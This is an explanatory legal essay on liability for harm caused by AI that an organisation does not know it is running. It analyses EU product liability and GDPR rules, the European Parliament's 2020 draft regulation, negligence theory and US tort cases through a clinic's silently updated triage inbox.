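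A clinic that hands out a device already on sale in the EU is more likely to be a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a liable business in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. The clinic can meet this duty with an invoice showing who supplied the device, so it does not need to know what the device contains.

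National law may impose more liability on distributors. Covington, a law firm tracking national adoption of the Directive, reports that Denmark's draft adds a separate fault-based liability for distributors. A Danish distributor would have to show that it was not at fault, and could be liable even if the careless party was a company further up the supply chain.

### Which kinds of harm count

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It therefore covers a laptop used both at home and at work, but not a plumber's van used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if the data is not used professionally at all, so the laptop's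 owner could claim for personal photographs but not for business tax files. National law determines whether the injured person can recover money for pain and suffering.

The Directive makes small claims easier by dropping the old €500 threshold for property damage, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The Directive also ends national caps on what a manufacturer pays for personal injury. Germany's cap was €85 million, according to Michot and Kristensen's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026).

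The patient's injury is clearly a kind of harm the Directive covers. Many other harms from unrecognised AI are not, because discrimination, invasions of privacy and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury to body or property) cannot by themselves support a claim. If a recruitment platform's update begins ranking applicants with a model that pushes older people down the list, an applicant who loses the job has no claim under the Directive against the employer or the platform. The same goes for a borrower whom a bank turns down because of a faulty score in a credit report it bought, and for a resident whose details leak through an employee's free transcription tool.

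Office software seldom injures anyone physically, so these are probably the harms that unrecognised AI causes most often. People who suffer them have to claim under anti-discrimination law, data protection law or contract, and the Directive does not affect those claims.

### Whether ignorance is ever an excuse

Article 11 lists the exemptions, which the defendant has to prove. Some concern the product's history, such as the defendant never having placed it on the market. Others concern the source of the defect, such as compliance with the law, or a component that became dangerous only because of the design of the product around it. None of them excuses a manufacturer for not knowing what its product contained.

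The development risk defence is the only one that mentions knowledge. A manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered while the product was within its control. Under the recitals, courts must measure this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the particular business knew. The hospital group that commissioned a booking system cannot rely on the defence by showing that its staff did not know about the model, because the software house knew and anyone could have found out by inspecting the code.

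The defence might help a vendor more, because nobody can fully predict what a trained model will do. But it applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, and a test on a few thousand old messages would probably have shown that the model ranked certain symptoms too low. Member states may also drop or restrict the defence. Covington reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while nine other countries, including Germany, have chosen to keep it.

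A manufacturer is also exempt if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, unless the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. The clinic's vendor therefore could not use this exemption if an update caused the defect, even though the messaging system was sound when it was sold years ago. A clinic that put its own name on the app could not use it either, because it agreed to let the vendor update the app and so had control of the updates.

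The injured person's knowledge does matter under the Directive, because it determines when the time limit for suing starts. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business. A patient with no reason to suspect that a model ranked the messages may therefore be able to sue much more than three years after the injury. The final limit is ten years from the date the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

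### What the patient can still claim from the clinic

The clinic is outside the Directive, but the rest of national law still applies to it. In Germany, the Civil Code makes people liable for harm they cause through fault, and the Bundesregierung confirms in its notes that the reform leaves such claims in place. Michot and Kristensen had thought it unsettled whether fault-based claims against manufacturers would survive, because the Directive forbids countries from adding stricter rules. That doubt does not affect a patient's claim that the clinic left a message unopened for two days, because the claim concerns the clinic's conduct, not how the software was made. The main question is then what a careful clinic should know about its software.

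Some users of technology can be liable without fault. The German notes give the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service fails. The carmaker and the navigation company are liable for the defect, and the car's keeper and driver can also be liable under the Road Traffic Act. The injured person can claim from the keeper's motor insurer, which can then recover the money from the companies. This is close to what supporters of strict liability want for AI, but it depends on a special statute and compulsory insurance, and clinics have nothing like it for their messaging systems.

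French law has a more general rule in its Civil Code, which makes a person liable for harm done by things in their custody. Lawyers usually understand this as liability that proof of careful behaviour does not remove. Custody traditionally means having the use, direction and control of the thing. It is unclear whether software is a "thing" in this sense. It is also unclear whether the clinic would be its custodian, since the clinic uses the ranking model but the vendor directs and controls it. French courts have sometimes divided custody between the person who handles an object and the company responsible for its internal structure, and a similar division here would point to the vendor. A special statute also generally requires French patients to prove fault when they sue over medical care, so the custody rule is more likely to matter to someone like a shopper knocked over by a cleaning robot.

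Data protection law applies to deployers directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For patients' messages, that is normally the clinic. Anyone who suffers damage from a breach of these duties can claim compensation from the controller, unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible. The German government points out that this claim can overlap with a product liability claim when software destroys someone's data, but the first is usually against the controller and the second against the manufacturer.

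The patient would have difficulty proving causation. The clinic may have broken the GDPR by letting the vendor run health data through a model without telling anyone, but the injury came from the delay, and a proper privacy notice would not have shortened it. A GDPR claim suits the resident whose details leaked through the transcription tool much better.

Regulators can also fine controllers. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German property company that had kept tenants' data for too long. Lawyers generally read the judgment as allowing fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, which rules out strict liability for fines. But a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this, and the regulator need not show that anyone in management knew.

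This is a standard of constructive knowledge, and the two clinics would probably fare differently under it. The one that never opened the release notes would struggle to show that it could not have known what was happening to its patients' data. The one that asked the vendor and received a false answer would have a good defence. The patient would get no money in either case, since fines go to the state.

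The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 together with the new product rules, and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. That could have helped a patient who had already shown that the clinic was careless. It would not have decided whether failing to notice the AI was careless, because the proposal left the meaning of fault largely to other laws.

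### Which products and which countries

The Directive covers products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products launched after 9 December, and the old law continued only for those launched before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The clinic bought its messaging system years ago, which suggests that the old law applies, and under that law it is unclear whether software is a product. The update may bring the system under the new rules. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, and if the modification comes through a software update, the relevant date is when the update takes effect. Turning an inbox into a triage tool plausibly counts as a substantial modification, unless the vendor had foreseen it in its first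 risk assessment. Gibson Dunn warns that any update made after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them, but the recitals treat only substantially modified products as new. A vendor could even argue that updating a system already in use doesn't qualify, because the binding articles speak of products "placed on the market", which means supplied for the first time.

If the vendor sent the update before 9 December 2026, the patient must rely on the old law, however recent the injury is. Claims under the old law could continue until about 2036, because the ten-year limit runs from the date each product went on sale. Much of the AI that vendors quietly added to office software between 2023 and 2026 will therefore never come under the new rules, unless later updates change it substantially.

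The patient's position also depends on the country. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the Directive, and several were late. Covington reported in August that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed their laws and that eight more countries had published bills. Germany, one of the eight, passed its act on 8 October and published it in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. At least four countries had therefore transposed the Directive by early December.

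Austria had not transposed the directive by 4 December, when Januschewsky found that the justice ministry's draft had been through consultation but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. France and Italy had not transposed it when Michot and Kristensen wrote in May. They expected Italy to meet the deadline and France to be well behind, as it was with the 1985 law, which it adopted only in 1998.

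Delay matters because a directive binds states and does not normally give one private party a claim against another, so a French patient could not simply sue the vendor under the Directive on 9 December. Michot and Kristensen expect French courts to interpret existing law in light of the new text in the meantime, which might be enough to cover software. In countries where courts are less willing to do this, the patient may for now have no clear strict liability claim against anyone, and a fault claim against the clinic could be the best option.

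## The case for liability when a reasonable check would have found the AI

Where product liability law gives the patient no claim against the clinic, the patient usually has to argue that the clinic was at fault because a careful clinic would have found out what its software was doing. Supporters of a negligence rule think the clinic should be liable only on that basis. It would be liable if it never opened the software's release notes, but not if it asked the vendor and received a false answer.

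Negligence also gives the clinic more reason to look than strict liability does. A search can help the clinic under either rule by preventing injuries, but under negligence it also gives the clinic a defence, even if the search missed something.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible. He argues that the better equipped a deployer is to judge whether to rely on a system, the greater its duty should be. In simple cases, where the deployer has all the relevant information, the result may be close to strict liability. Earlier in the article, however, he calls strict liability necessary because victims who cannot protect themselves should not bear the harm.

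Herbosch expects careless deployers to be those that pick an unsuitable system or fail to supervise it. The clinic never picked the ranking model and did not know there was anything to supervise, so its carelessness has to lie in not finding out about the model. A clinic might reply that it could not foresee harm from a model it had never heard of. Herbosch answers a similar argument by saying that negligence requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. Any clinic can foresee that a patient may suffer if nobody reads an urgent message in time.

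### How much looking is enough

The Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, is a common American test for carelessness. Under this test, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the size of the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the chance of that harm.

Suppose it costs the clinic $600 a year in staff time to read its vendors' release notes, and each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that an unread note leads to an injury costing $500,000. The expected harm is $1,000 a year, so the clinic is careless if it doesn't read them. A florist might use the same software for customers' emails, where the worst likely result is a late bouquet. Even if that happened once every ten years and cost $60, the expected harm would be $6 a year, so the florist could reasonably leave the notes unread.

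Whether a clinic should have checked its software for AI depends partly on how likely the software was to contain it, judged by what the clinic could have known before the accident. That likelihood has risen. Ten years ago, a practice manager had little reason to suspect that an inbox contained a trained model. AI now increasingly arrives inside ordinary software, so a manager who assumes that an update changed nothing takes a bigger risk than one who assumed the same thing then. The duty to check can therefore grow without new legislation.

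### A hospital and a five-person shop

Suppose a hospital runs 800 programs, each with monthly release notes that take ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take 1,600 hours a year, nearly one full-time job. A hospital could afford that, but it would do better to start with the programs that can hurt patients, such as those that set doses or decide whom a nurse calls first. It could ask their vendors in writing whether the product contains a model and what has changed, and insist on a contract that requires notice before any AI feature goes live. If a vendor's written answer were false, it would be good evidence in court for the hospital and against the vendor.

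A hospital's IT department can also scan for shadow AI. These scans have limits, so a court probably shouldn't treat one as a complete search or blame a hospital just because its scan missed something.

The cheapest step is probably to name a person who is responsible for knowing what AI the hospital uses. Otherwise, release notes may go to someone who has left, and a nurse who notices something odd has nobody to tell. This person needs enough authority to delay a purchase or have a feature switched off.

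A five-person bakery with six programs has much less to search. The owner could read the same monthly notes in twelve hours a year, and can find most shadow AI by asking the other four people what they use. Nobody would expect the bakery to monitor its network traffic. But suppose the company that runs its ordering website adds an assistant that answers customers' questions, and the assistant wrongly tells someone with a nut allergy that a cake is safe. The bakery could then cause as serious an injury as a hospital could. A reasonable owner would occasionally look at the website as a customer does, and would probably notice the assistant within a minute.

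A reasonable search therefore depends mostly on how the software could harm people, and then on what the organisation can afford. Small organisations can often afford less, but a bakery's size doesn't excuse skipping a check that takes a minute.

### When nobody else is looking either

The clinic might defend itself by showing that no other clinic in town reads release notes. Courts accept this kind of evidence because a trade's usual practice helps show which precautions are practical and worth their cost. Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, part of a torts textbook, says that custom is especially useful where the same facts recur across an industry.

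Published standards are useful in much the same way. If a hospital association advises its members to ask their vendors about AI every year, the advice shows that the step is known and feasible. Following it is good evidence that a hospital took care, while ignoring it calls for an explanation. But a court need not treat a standard as decisive, because it can be out of date, or the firms that have to meet it may have written it to suit themselves.

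The classic American authority on careless customs is Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered at the Breakwater, some of them because of such a report. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios were not working.

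The tugs' owner could argue that radios were not customary, since only one company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned crews of dangers they could learn about in no other way. He held the tugs liable, formally because they were unseaworthy, but lawyers cite the case mainly as authority on reasonable care.

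The radio was an easy way to find out about a danger, as release notes are. The clinic's defence that other clinics don't read them either is therefore weak, provided that reading them is as easy and useful as listening to a forecast. If vendors write "performance improvements" whatever they have changed, the notes are less useful than a forecast and the defence is stronger.

The tugs' masters had bought the radios on board for themselves. Hand called them "partly a toy", and the owner neither supplied nor supervised them. This resembles shadow AI, since staff used their own technology at work and the company took no interest in it. The comparison is loose because the radios would have prevented harm, whereas an employee's chatbot may cause it. But the owner could not escape liability by saying the radios were the crew's own business.

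The case also helps show which period a court should examine. The court thought the masters had navigated well enough once past the Breakwater, but the failure came earlier, when the tugs went to sea without working radios. A court could similarly find that a clinic did nothing wrong on the day of the injury but had been careless years before, when it let every department buy software without telling anyone.

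### The European Parliament's draft

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. One article of the draft deals with AI that starts running without its operator's knowledge. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the Commission to propose this one.

The draft adopted the expert group's distinction between frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator was anyone who had some control over a system's risks and benefited from its operation. Control included any action that influenced the system, such as determining its input. The clinic would probably have qualified, because it had patients send messages through the system and the definition did not require it to know about the model. The vendor would have been a backend operator unless product liability law covered it.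 If both were operators, the patient could have claimed the full amount from either, and they would then have split the cost according to how much control each had.

The draft imposed strict liability for high-risk systems. Under Article 4(3), an operator could not escape liability by arguing that it had been diligent or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure would excuse it. The draft also required frontend operators of these systems to have insurance, and capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million. A deployer that did not know about its AI could hardly have checked that its insurance covered the system.

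An annex was to list every high-risk system. The recitals contrast people in a public square, whom the operator cannot identify in advance, with surgical patients, who are known and have usually agreed to the system's use. The clinic's patients fall in between, since the clinic knows who they are but they never agreed to a model nobody had told them about. The European Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed such a system, the listing would apply back to the first proven incident. A clinic that had taken every reasonable care could therefore lose its defence after the injury.

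Article 8 covered all other AI. It made operators liable only if they were at fault, but they had to prove that they were not, on one of two grounds. Article 8(2)(a) excused an operator if the system "was activated without his or her knowledge" and the operator had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent that. Article 8(2)(b) excused an operator that had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates.

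An operator therefore could not rely on ignorance alone. The clinic with the unopened release notes would have lost, because it could not show that it had taken any measures. The clinic that questioned its vendor would have had a good chance, though "all reasonable and necessary measures" is a demanding standard, and the patient's lawyer would have asked why the contract let the vendor add features without notice. The patient would not have had to find out who at the clinic had read what. The rule would have given patients much of the easier proof that supporters claim for strict liability, while still letting a diligent clinic avoid liability.

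The wording fits unrecognised AI imperfectly. "Activated" suggests that somebody switched a machine on. The clinic knew its messaging system was running but did not know that it had become AI. It could reasonably argue that the vendor activated a new AI system by sending the update. But the draft required measures to avoid activation, and reading the notes after an update has gone live comes too late for that. A contract that banned silent changes would have fitted the text better than a search. A court might have read the provision generously, since a clinic that finds a model soon after it arrives can still prevent the injury.

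The second ground would rarely have helped an unaware deployer, which can hardly prove that it chose a suitable AI system when it did not know it had one. It also required the clinic to install every update, even though the model had arrived in one. A clinic that refused updates to keep AI out could not have used this ground and would have had to rely on the first.

The draft's recitals also tie the expected diligence to the type of system, the right at risk, and the size and likelihood of the harm. They take into account an operator's limited knowledge of the algorithm and set a lower standard for consumers than for professionals. An operator that chose a certified system would have been presumed to have taken care in selecting it, which would have given a published standard more legal weight than custom usually has. The draft would also have required the producer to cooperate and give information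 to either side on request, so the clinic could have asked the vendor what the update did.

The Commission never proposed this regulation, and it withdrew its own, narrower AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's text never became law, but it shows how a legislature could write a negligence rule for AI an organisation did not know it was running.

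### Benefits, bankruptcy and proof

Ramakrishnan offers the fullest recent defence of negligence for AI, but he writes about developers and mentions deployers mainly in passing. In one example, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He thinks it may be right to hold the university liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect the university would be careless. That fits a negligence rule for deployers, although the university knew it was using AI.

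His first argument is that strict liability suppresses benefits to other people. It affects small design choices as well as decisions about whether to offer a product at all. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses its model's dosage answers to harm themselves will make the model refuse such questions too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its choice was unjustified.

This argument applies mainly after a deployer has found the AI. A clinic that discovers the ranking model has to decide whether to keep it. Under negligence, it can keep a useful model and add a safeguard, such as a daily check for unopened messages, without being liable for every mistake that remains.

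His second argument is about insolvency. He imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer way might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, which might save the company.

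This may apply even better to small deployers, since a single serious injury could bankrupt them. Suppose the bakery is worth $100,000 and has no insurance. Each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that AI it hasn't noticed causes a $2 million injury, and a $450 search would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The search would prevent $8,000 of expected harm, so the bakery ought to do it. But the bakery can never lose more than $100,000, so under strict liability its expected loss is $500 a year without the search and $100 with it. The search saves the owner only $400, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, a bakery that searches owes nothing, so the search saves the full $500 and the owner has a reason to do it.

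The example depends on the numbers. If the search cost $600, neither rule would make it worthwhile for the owner. Insurance would also change the result, especially if the insurer checked what AI its customers used. The example also assumes that the owner knows roughly what the law requires, and a baker may well not. Ramakrishnan adds that, under negligence, a company's lawyer can tell its managers that following best practice will protect them. That advice would help a hospital employee who is asking for money for an AI inventory, but it wouldn't help a bakery, which has no one in that role.

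In his third argument, he answers the complaint that carelessness is hard to prove. He would let a jury infer negligence from an egregious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. This builds on an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

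The inference is weak against a deployer, but there is still reason to put the burden on the clinic, as Article 8 did, because the clinic has the emails, the contracts and the staff who know what happened. Proof is also simpler because a patient doesn't need an expert to explain an unopened email, whereas Ramakrishnan worries that few experts are both able and willing to testify against a leading developer.

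### Whether courts can set the standard

Ramakrishnan argues that courts can apply negligence to AI without understanding how a model works. Courts already judge human mistakes without understanding the brain, and they can look at a company's policies, decisions and accident rates. He is responding to scholars who think AI is too complicated for negligence, and he cites Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who expect cases about highly automated cars to turn into costly arguments over obscure engineering failures.

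The reply is stronger for unrecognised AI because the court is judging the deployer's checks, such as whether somebody should have read a notice, asked a question or noticed that the inbox had changed. Judges already decide similar questions about wet floors and unlocked doors. The model's inner workings may still matter for causation.

*The T.J. Hooper* is a good answer to another objection from supporters of other rules, that a new technology has no custom by which to judge anyone. There was no settled custom on radios either, since some tugs had them and others did not. Hand still said that those who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". A court can reason the same way if some clinics ask their vendors about AI and others don't.

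But Hand had unusually good evidence. Other masters had chosen to shelter from the same weather on the same day, and he remarked that courts seldom have such impartial experts. A court looking at the clinic would have to imagine what a careful manager would have done while already knowing that a patient had been hurt, and that knowledge makes almost any unread email look important.

Deployers also need to know in advance how much searching is enough. A hospital can take legal advice, but a bakery may well either ignore the question or buy a compliance service it doesn't need. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should dismiss many weak negligence claims against developers early. Judges could similarly rule that a florist has no duty to investigate its email software. Legislatures could go further and list the steps that count as reasonable care, as the European Parliament did with certification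 and updates. A list would be easier for small firms to follow, but it might protect a clinic that had completed every step even though its nurses were openly asking why the messages were out of order.

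## How American tort law would decide such a case

No American court appears to have decided whether an organisation must pay for harm done by AI it did not know it was running. A judge would have to reason from older cases about spilled milk, failed brakes and a broken dental needle. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is mostly state law, so courts in different states could answer differently. But in nearly every state the patient's first claim against the clinic would be for negligence, and that claim could succeed without any mention of AI.

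### The late message

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the clinic owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage. Duty is the easiest of these to show, because a clinic owes reasonable care to the people it treats. If it invites them to write in about their symptoms, that care surely includes reading what they write.

To show breach, the patient can simply argue that a careful clinic does not leave any message unopened for two days, whether the delay came from a ranking model, a nurse on holiday or a software fault.

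The clinic's best reply may be that this is a malpractice case. Most states judge professional medical care by what competent doctors ordinarily do, and the patient usually needs an expert to establish that standard. Custom therefore counts for more than it did in *The T.J. Hooper*, where Hand could find a whole trade careless. If clinics commonly take two days to answer messages, the patient could lose a malpractice claim. But courts often treat clerical failures as ordinary negligence, and leaving a message unopened looks clerical. The clinic would correctly answer that deciding whom to see first is medical judgment.

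To prove causation, the patient must normally show that a prompt reply would more likely than not have prevented the injury, though some states require less. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, although he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis.

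The clinic might also argue that the vendor's update was the real cause of the injury. This argument rarely succeeds, because an injury can have several legal causes, and someone else's later act normally relieves a defendant of liability only if it was unforeseeable. A clinic can foresee that delays will happen, even if it cannot foresee every reason for them.

The patient can recover medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. The clinic's ignorance would probably spare it punitive damages, which most states reserve for malice or conscious disregard of a known risk.

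So the clinic may well be liable just for reading an urgent message late. Its ignorance of the model matters when the patient can't point to any other carelessness. Suppose the clinic tells patients that it answers messages within two working days and that they should phone about anything urgent. A court might then find a two-day wait reasonable, and the patient would have to argue that the clinic should have known its software had started pushing some messages to the back. Or suppose the clinic's prescribing software begins using a model to suggest doses, and the model suggests one that is wrong but believable. Staff would then have no obvious sign of a problem, as they would with a late message.

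A patient who complains that nobody read the release notes must also show that reading them would have changed something. A practice manager who learnt that messages now appeared "in order of predicted urgency" might have welcomed the feature and left it on. The patient would have to persuade the jury that a careful manager would also have added a check on the messages at the bottom of the list.

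### Spilled milk and silent updates

American courts have long decided cases about dangers a business did not know about, mostly involving customers who slipped in shops. A shop does not guarantee its customers' safety, but it is liable if its staff carelessly created the hazard, if it knew of the hazard, or if the hazard had been there long enough for a careful shop to find it. Lawyers call this last condition constructive notice.

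In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a man fell on the museum's front steps and, as he fell, saw a piece of waxy paper by his foot. New York's highest court held that a hazard must be "visible and apparent" and must have existed long enough for employees to discover and remedy it. The man lost because nobody had seen the paper before the fall and he did not describe it as dirty or worn, so it could have landed there minutes earlier. In *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1911), a passenger who slipped on a banana peel won because the peel was black, flattened and gritty, and a jury could infer that it had been on the station platform for some time.

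The same idea applies to hospitals. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital itself owes patients a duty to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, but that the patient must show the hospital knew or should have known of the defect or procedure that caused the harm. Courts could reasonably treat a clinic's messaging software the same way.

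If the vendor switched the ranking on yesterday, a clinic that reads release notes once a month has had no fair chance to find it and would probably win on this point. The result could change if the vendor had announced the feature weeks earlier, because the clinic would then have had enough time to learn of it. It could also change if the clinic's own technician had switched the feature on, because a patient doesn't have to prove that a business had notice of a hazard its own staff created. It might then not matter that the technician didn't know "smart sort" was AI, but the patient would still have to show that turning it on without a check was careless.

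If the vendor switched the ranking on a year ago, the clinic has had ample time to discover it, with twelve sets of release notes and some 250 working days on which a nurse looked at an inbox that was not sorted by date. But the hazard must also have been visible. If the notes mentioned only "performance improvements" and the order always looked plausible, the model may have been as hard to notice after a year as on the first day.

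No fixed period separates the two cases. Courts ask how often a careful business would have checked, which depends on how likely the hazard is and how badly it could hurt someone. A supermarket may need to check its floor several times a day, while a clinic could reasonably check its vendors' notices monthly, or more often for software that decides which patient a nurse sees first.

Often the patient will not know when the feature went live. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk and could not prove how long it had been there, and Kmart had no record of when anyone had last checked the aisle. California's Supreme Court held that if a shop has not inspected within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that the hazard existed long enough for the shop to have found it. By the same reasoning, a clinic that never checks its software would struggle to argue that the feature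 might have been too new for it to have found.

Some states relax the notice requirement for businesses whose way of operating makes hazards likely. In *Wollerman v. Grand Union Stores* (1966), a customer slipped on a string bean in a shop that sold beans loose from open bins. New Jersey's Supreme Court did not require her to prove notice, and left it to the shop to show that it had taken care. A patient could similarly argue that a clinic running thirty programs that vendors can change overnight has chosen a way of operating that makes unannounced changes inevitable. However, courts have mostly limited this rule to self-service shops and similar businesses, and some states reject it.

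### When somebody else's carelessness counts

Constructive notice concerns the clinic's own failure to look. Under other doctrines, the clinic can be liable for someone else's carelessness, regardless of what its managers knew or could have found out.

Vicarious liability is the most important of these for shadow AI. Suppose a nurse pastes patients' messages into a public chatbot each morning and handles them in the order it gives her, although the clinic has banned this. The ban probably would not protect the clinic from liability. American courts ask whether the employee was doing her job, and an employee can do her job in a forbidden way. Sorting messages was the nurse's job, and she used the chatbot to do it. The clinic would have a better defence if she had been using its computer to give friends paid advice.

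The patient must still show that the nurse was careless. That is fairly easy if she never looked at the messages the chatbot put last. If she opened every message the same day and used the chatbot only to decide where to begin, perhaps nobody was careless. The clinic could also be directly at fault for failing to train or supervise her, but that claim again depends on what its managers should have known.

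No employee chose the ranking model that arrived in the vendor's update, so vicarious liability for employees does not apply unless a nurse or manager made a separate mistake. Otherwise, the patient would have to hold the clinic liable for the vendor's conduct. Businesses are usually not liable for their independent contractors, but courts have made exceptions, including when the business chose the contractor carelessly. A patient may also be able to sue a hospital over a contractor who reasonably appeared to be on its staff, and a messaging page showing only the clinic's name might create a similar impression.

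The exception that matters most for unrecognised AI is the nondelegable duty. Someone who owes such a duty can hire another person to do the work, but is still liable if that person does it carelessly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and she hit another car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect a problem. California's Supreme Court declined to make drivers strictly liable for their brakes, but held that she could not pass on her duty to maintain them, so she was liable if the mechanic had been careless.

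The driver in that case was about as innocent as the clinic that questioned its vendor and got a false answer. If reading patients' messages in time were a nondelegable duty, both that clinic and the one that ignored its release notes would be liable for the vendor's carelessness. Medical care has some precedent for this. In *Jackson v. Power* (1987), Alaska's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not delegate its duty to provide careful emergency care, and so could be liable for a doctor who was an independent contractor. Alaska's legislature later cut the rule back, and many other states never adopted it.

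A court would also have to decide whether the vendor was doing the clinic's work or had just sold it a tool. A mechanic who overhauls a car's brakes is doing the owner's maintenance, but courts do not normally hold a careful driver liable for bad brakes fitted at the factory. Software that the vendor hosts, updates and runs every day seems closer to the mechanic's work, but the law on this is not settled. Even if a court agreed, the patient would have to prove that the vendor was careless, since a nondelegable duty would only make the clinic liable for the vendor's fault.

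### Sellers pay without fault, users usually do not

In the 1960s American courts began to make sellers strictly liable for defective products. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies the rule to businesses that sell the product, even if they took all possible care. The rule covers retailers as well as manufacturers, partly because retailers can press manufacturers for safer goods and recover the damages they pay from them.

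This would be less strict for the vendor than it sounds. For design claims, many states now follow the later Restatement on product liability and require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The patient might suggest a limit on how long any message can wait, an inexpensive change that the vendor would struggle to call unreasonable. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

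The clinic sells medical care, and courts have mostly refused to treat providers of care as sellers of the things they use. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a case close to the clinic's, a needle with a hidden flaw broke in a patient's jaw while her dentist was giving an injection. The New Jersey court accepted that the dentist had not been careless and would not hold him strictly liable, because he had used the needle rather than sold it and was no better able than the patient to find the flaw.

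Two years later the state's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Newmark v. Gimbel's*, where a beauty parlour's hair-waving lotion had injured a customer's scalp. The court reasoned that the parlour, unlike a dentist doing professional work, was supplying the lotion as part of a commercial service. That distinction could expose deployers outside medicine to liability. A gym that gives members an app to plan their workouts looks more like the beauty parlour than the dentist, and if an update adds a model that recommends a dangerous exercise, the member could at least argue that the gym supplied a defective product. An office that uses software only internally would be safer.

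For businesses that do sell a product, many states have innocent-seller statutes, which protect a shop or distributor that merely passed the product on and leave the injured person to sue the manufacturer. Under Texas's statute, which is typical of the stronger ones, a seller that did not make the product is not liable unless an exception applies, for example because it altered the product, helped design it, or actually knew of the defect when it supplied it. Illinois, with similar exceptions, allows a seller to be dismissed from a strict liability claim once it has identified the manufacturer and the injured person has sued that company.

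Suppose a Texas pharmacy sells a blood-pressure monitor whose app contains a model that misses dangerous readings. The pharmacy is a seller whether or not it knew about the defect, but the state's innocent-seller statute protects it unless it knew or another exception applies. A pharmacist who knew that the app used AI, but not that it missed readings, would still be protected. Such statutes commonly remove this protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the jurisdiction of the state's courts, which may well happen with small foreign software firms.

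### Hiring software and disparate impact

A job applicant whom a model ranks last has no physical injury and usually no negligence claim. Discrimination law may help, because part of it applies regardless of what the employer knew. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that looks neutral is unlawful if it disproportionately excludes people of a particular race or sex, for example, and the employer cannot justify it, normally as job-related and necessary for the business. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and held that an employer's good intentions do not make such a practice lawful. Federal law on age bias has a similar rule, but gives employers an easier defence if they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

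An employer cannot escape liability by saying it did not know its recruitment software had started ranking applicants. It may be worse off than an employer that chose the model, because it has to justify a practice it cannot describe. Its ignorance does affect how much it may owe. Under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, an applicant who proves disparate impact can get lost pay but no punitive damages, which require intentional discrimination.

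The leading case on AI and hiring is against a vendor. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and been rejected for all of them. Four other applicants over forty gave similar accounts, each describing at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met.

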